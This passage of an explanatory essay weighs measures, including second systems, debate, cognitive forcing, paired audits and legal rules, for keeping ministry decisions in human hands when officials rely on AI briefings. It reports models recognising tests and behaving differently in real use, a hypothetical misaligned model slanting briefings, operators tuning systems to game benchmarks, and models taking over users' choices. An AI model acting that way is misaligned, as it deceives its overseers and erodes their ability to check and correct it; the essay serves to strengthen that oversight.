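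The public can therefore debate surrendering control more easily than it can debate briefings. Voters can reject a proposal to let AI govern, and most politicians would probably oppose it. But a thousand officials could start relying on the same summary without anyone proposing it, even if each of them sincerely agreed with Altman and Wang that humans should stay in charge.

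## Measures that could keep decisions in human hands, and how well they work

The ministry would need measures that work for an official with forty files and one afternoon, because agreeing that humans should stay in charge does little to help that official. The measures act at different steps, from what the briefing contains to what happens if the ministry wants to stop using the system. The evidence for some is much better than for others.

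### A second AI system

A second AI system can correct the first one's retrieval and summaries only if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A ministry that buys the two best systems may therefore get less independence than it expects. Models probably share mistakes partly because developers train them on much of the same text and use similar methods.

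AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ is as good as averaging 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones, which is about 1.2 when ρ is 0.77. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

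A similar calculation applies to the hydrologist's letter. If each system misses it with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When each system has a 10 per cent chance of missing the letter, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent if they are independent and 7.9 per cent if the correlation is 0.77, so the second system would hardly help. Searching an archive differs from forecasting, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. The ministry could probably reduce it by giving the second system its own search index, or by having the records office send letters from outside experts straight to the official.

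Shared errors also matter across institutions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been unrelated, though some of them may have been unsuitable. Similarly, if one ministry's system ignores a resident's objection, another ministry's system may ignore it too.

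### Making AI advisers argue

The ministry can force two systems to disagree by assigning them opposite sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer and took questions, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

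The debate group started below the 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return towards that level. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could also be luck. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, found a similar gap that was unlikely to be luck, with 70.1 per cent accuracy after a debate and 60.0 per cent after a single adviser.

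Even with the debate, participants in the first study got more than four in ten answers wrong. Combining their votes in small groups raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, but discussing the debate together added nothing. A ministry could have three officials read the same debate and vote without conferring, though this would triple the reading time.

Letting another AI system judge the debate would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results when they tried this. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Debate also can't supply evidence that neither side has. If the search index lacks the hydrologist's letter, both systems will argue fluently without mentioning it.

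### Getting officials to use other sources

Even if a ministry links every sentence of a briefing to its source, readers may not follow the links. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran a field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing internet censorship. Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Those who were also encouraged for four months to visit blocked Western news sites read more of this information and kept doing so after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes changed substantially.

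The experiment suggests that a slanted source can keep its influence even when alternatives are free, because few people seek them out, but that this demand can change. A few months of compulsory reading from other sources might give officials a habit that a link to those sources would not. Unlike students browsing the news, officials have a professional duty to be informed, but they also have a backlog of work that limits their time to read. Chen and Yang found that students passed on only a little of what they learned, so a ministry shouldn't count on one curious official to inform the rest.

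### Deciding before reading the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they can accept a recommendation, for instance by hiding the AI's answer until they have written down their own. It is meant to influence both individual decisions and how reliance grows over time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. Explanations sometimes made people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out.

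The method does not always work. When 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three versions of it did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgments. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. The most effective versions also tend to annoy people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which users found them frustrating or cumbersome. Officials who have to enter an opinion before every briefing will soon start entering a placeholder, such as "no view yet", instead of forming one.

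To form a view of the barrier, the official would first have to read some of the original documents. Suppose the file contains 3,000 documents and the official reads 30 at random. The chance of finding the hydrologist's letter is only 1 per cent. But if the briefing omits a group of 150 objections, the official has a nearly 80 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. Random reading is therefore much more likely to expose a pattern of omissions than a single one.

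An official who wants to catch a single misread letter should sample from a smaller pile, such as the letters from outside experts. If there are 20 of those and the misread letter is among them, reading ten at random gives an even chance of finding it. Someone has to sort the letters without relying on the briefing system, though, because a system that misread the letter might also misfile it.

### A comparison audit for the ministry

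An audit can reveal a slant across many decisions that no official could see in one file. Suppose the ministry decides on 2,000 projects a year and randomly picks 200 for human teams to brief without AI. It could then compare approval rates between the two groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point slant, it would need about 870 unaided files, which would take more than four years to collect.

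The audit needs fewer files if it uses each selected file twice. The AI system and a human team both write a briefing in the same format, and two officials decide independently, each having read only one. Because both officials judge the same project, differences between projects don't distort the comparison. If the officials disagree on 10 per cent of files, about 310 files are enough to detect the same five-point slant towards approval. The official with the AI briefing would approve about 23 of the 31 disputed projects, and the other official would approve 8. If officials disagreed twice as often for reasons unrelated to the slant, the audit would need about twice as many files.

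Engineers could then investigate the disputed projects in full, in case the human team is the biased one. If each human briefing takes ten working days, the audit's 310 briefings would occupy 14 people for a year.

The ministry could test the system itself for much less by swapping two contractors' names in copies of old files and checking whether the briefings change. A change might expose a supplier's stake in one of the firms. But models can often recognise when they are being tested, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench*, so a system could behave well in a test and differently at work. The paired audit is harder to recognise because it uses only real files awaiting decisions.

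Even so, it would probably miss a rare slant. A system that favoured a contractor in one file in fifty would do so in only about six of the 310.

### Practising without the system

If an audit finds a slant, the ministry must be able to act on it. Regular exercises in working without AI reduce the exit cost and show which tasks officials have forgotten how to do. If officials handle a third as many files without AI, four weeks of exercises a year would reduce the ministry's annual output by about 5 per cent. If a tested fallback cut the exit cost in the earlier illustration from $50 million to $30 million, the annual loss the ministry would tolerate would fall from $5 million to $3 million.

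An exercise in working without the AI system can easily become a formality, because staff who know the system will soon return can postpone the difficult cases, as people do in an outage. The exercise has to include some hard cases with real deadlines, which means accepting that some decisions will be made later or less well.

It is also unclear how much practice people need. If lost skill caused the fall in detection at the Polish clinics, continuing to do some colonoscopies without AI did not prevent it. The single-session experiment with software engineers suggests that new staff may benefit more from working without the system at first.

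The ministry also has to keep some engineers whose main job is to understand flood barriers. Every other measure depends on them, because someone has to settle disputed files and recognise that a letter about sinking ground is important. Their salaries will look like waste in years when the system works well.

### Choosing models that leave decisions to people

Developers could also train models to support their users' judgment instead of replacing it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six relevant behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Average scores ranged from 24 per cent for asking clarifying questions to 42 per cent for respecting a user's unusual values. When asked to make a major life decision for someone, a typical model expressed some hesitation and then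 recommended a course of action.

A developer's newer models can lose safeguards that its earlier ones had. On a test of whether models decline to act as a user's partner or professional adviser, several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Models with better general performance did not reliably score higher. A ministry would therefore have to repeat its tests after every update.

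*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a newer benchmark by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, covers longer conversations. They tested ten recent models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns, checking separately whether a model did something helpful and whether it avoided something harmful.

| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
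|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Giving information without taking over the choice | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure job against an offer in another city. The model suggested a way to compare them and asked sensible questions. When the user grew impatient and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." It later admitted that it had been too certain. An official who is keeping a minister waiting might press an AI briefing system for an answer in the same way.

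The simulated users were deliberately persistent, so the failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Another AI model did the scoring, and it agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Neither benchmark tests how a model briefs an official from a large archive, so a system could score well on both and still leave out the letter. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model implies that a briefing that makes no recommendation can steer a decision just as strongly through its choice of evidence.

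Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets, since a model could learn to ask a clarifying question every time without becoming more useful. Users may also prefer a quick answer, so training models to hold back could lower user approval, which much of the training rewards.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with steering most directly in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A supplier who secretly slanted briefings towards an unsafe barrier might break this rule, though a prosecutor would have to prove the technique and the likely harm. The ban would not cover a system that drops letters because it reads handwriting badly.

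Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively. They should be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and override it. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

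Even then, the duty may not apply to the flood ministry. The Act lists the purposes that make a stand-alone system high-risk, such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits, and briefings on construction projects are not clearly on the list. The official already has the right to override the system, so Article 14 would help mainly if it made the ministry give officials the time and training to use that right.

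Rules on advertising in chatbots have developed quickly, mostly to protect consumers and children. ChatGPT was due to start showing advertisements across Europe in late August 2026 (Euronews, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*, 2026). On 31 August, the EU added ChatGPT to a list of services under stricter rules, making it the first AI chatbot on the list (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). In the United States, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures and lists a Utah law that covers advertising within chatbot conversations. California has restricted advertising in companion chatbots available to children (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*).

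The US House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill dated August, comes closer to addressing the ministry's problem. It would require companies to disclose when a commercial deal influences an answer, including through ranking or omission, and to keep a register of such deals. But it covers only consumer tools with more than 50,000 monthly users, which excludes a ministry's internal system. Disclosure may also do little by itself, since "Sponsored" labels barely reduced persuasion in the book experiment. The ministry could protect itself better with a contract that bans paid promotion and requires the supplier to report every change to the system's instructions.

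### Accidents, operators and misaligned models

Accidental steering is the easiest kind to deal with, because it doesn't adapt to the ministry's precautions. A system that reads handwriting badly will keep dropping letters whether or not anyone is checking. A sample of originals, an audit, or a second system that reads handwriting better can find the fault. Tests of human agency can also help the ministry avoid a model that habitually takes over decisions.

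An operator that slants a system on purpose can plan around any check it knows about. It could tune the system to do well on a public benchmark, or strengthen the slant to overcome the opinions officials form before they see its output. Systems from unrelated suppliers are more useful against such an operator, as are audits in which the operator can't tell which files the ministry has selected. Legal penalties also work if someone can prove what happened.

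Legal penalties for the developer cannot deter a misaligned model. Benchmarks also offer weak protection if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. A debate between two copies of the model would be little better, because both might pursue the same outcome. An audit of files from real use could still detect a frequent slant, whatever its cause. A cap on reliance would also limit the model's influence over each decision, regardless of its aims. Wiping the model's memory removes its incentive to build reliance only if it seeks approval.

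Engineers who can read a soil survey and write a briefing by hand protect the ministry in all three cases, as long as they get their documents from the archive, not the system. But they are expensive, and keeping them will be harder to justify the better the system appears to work.
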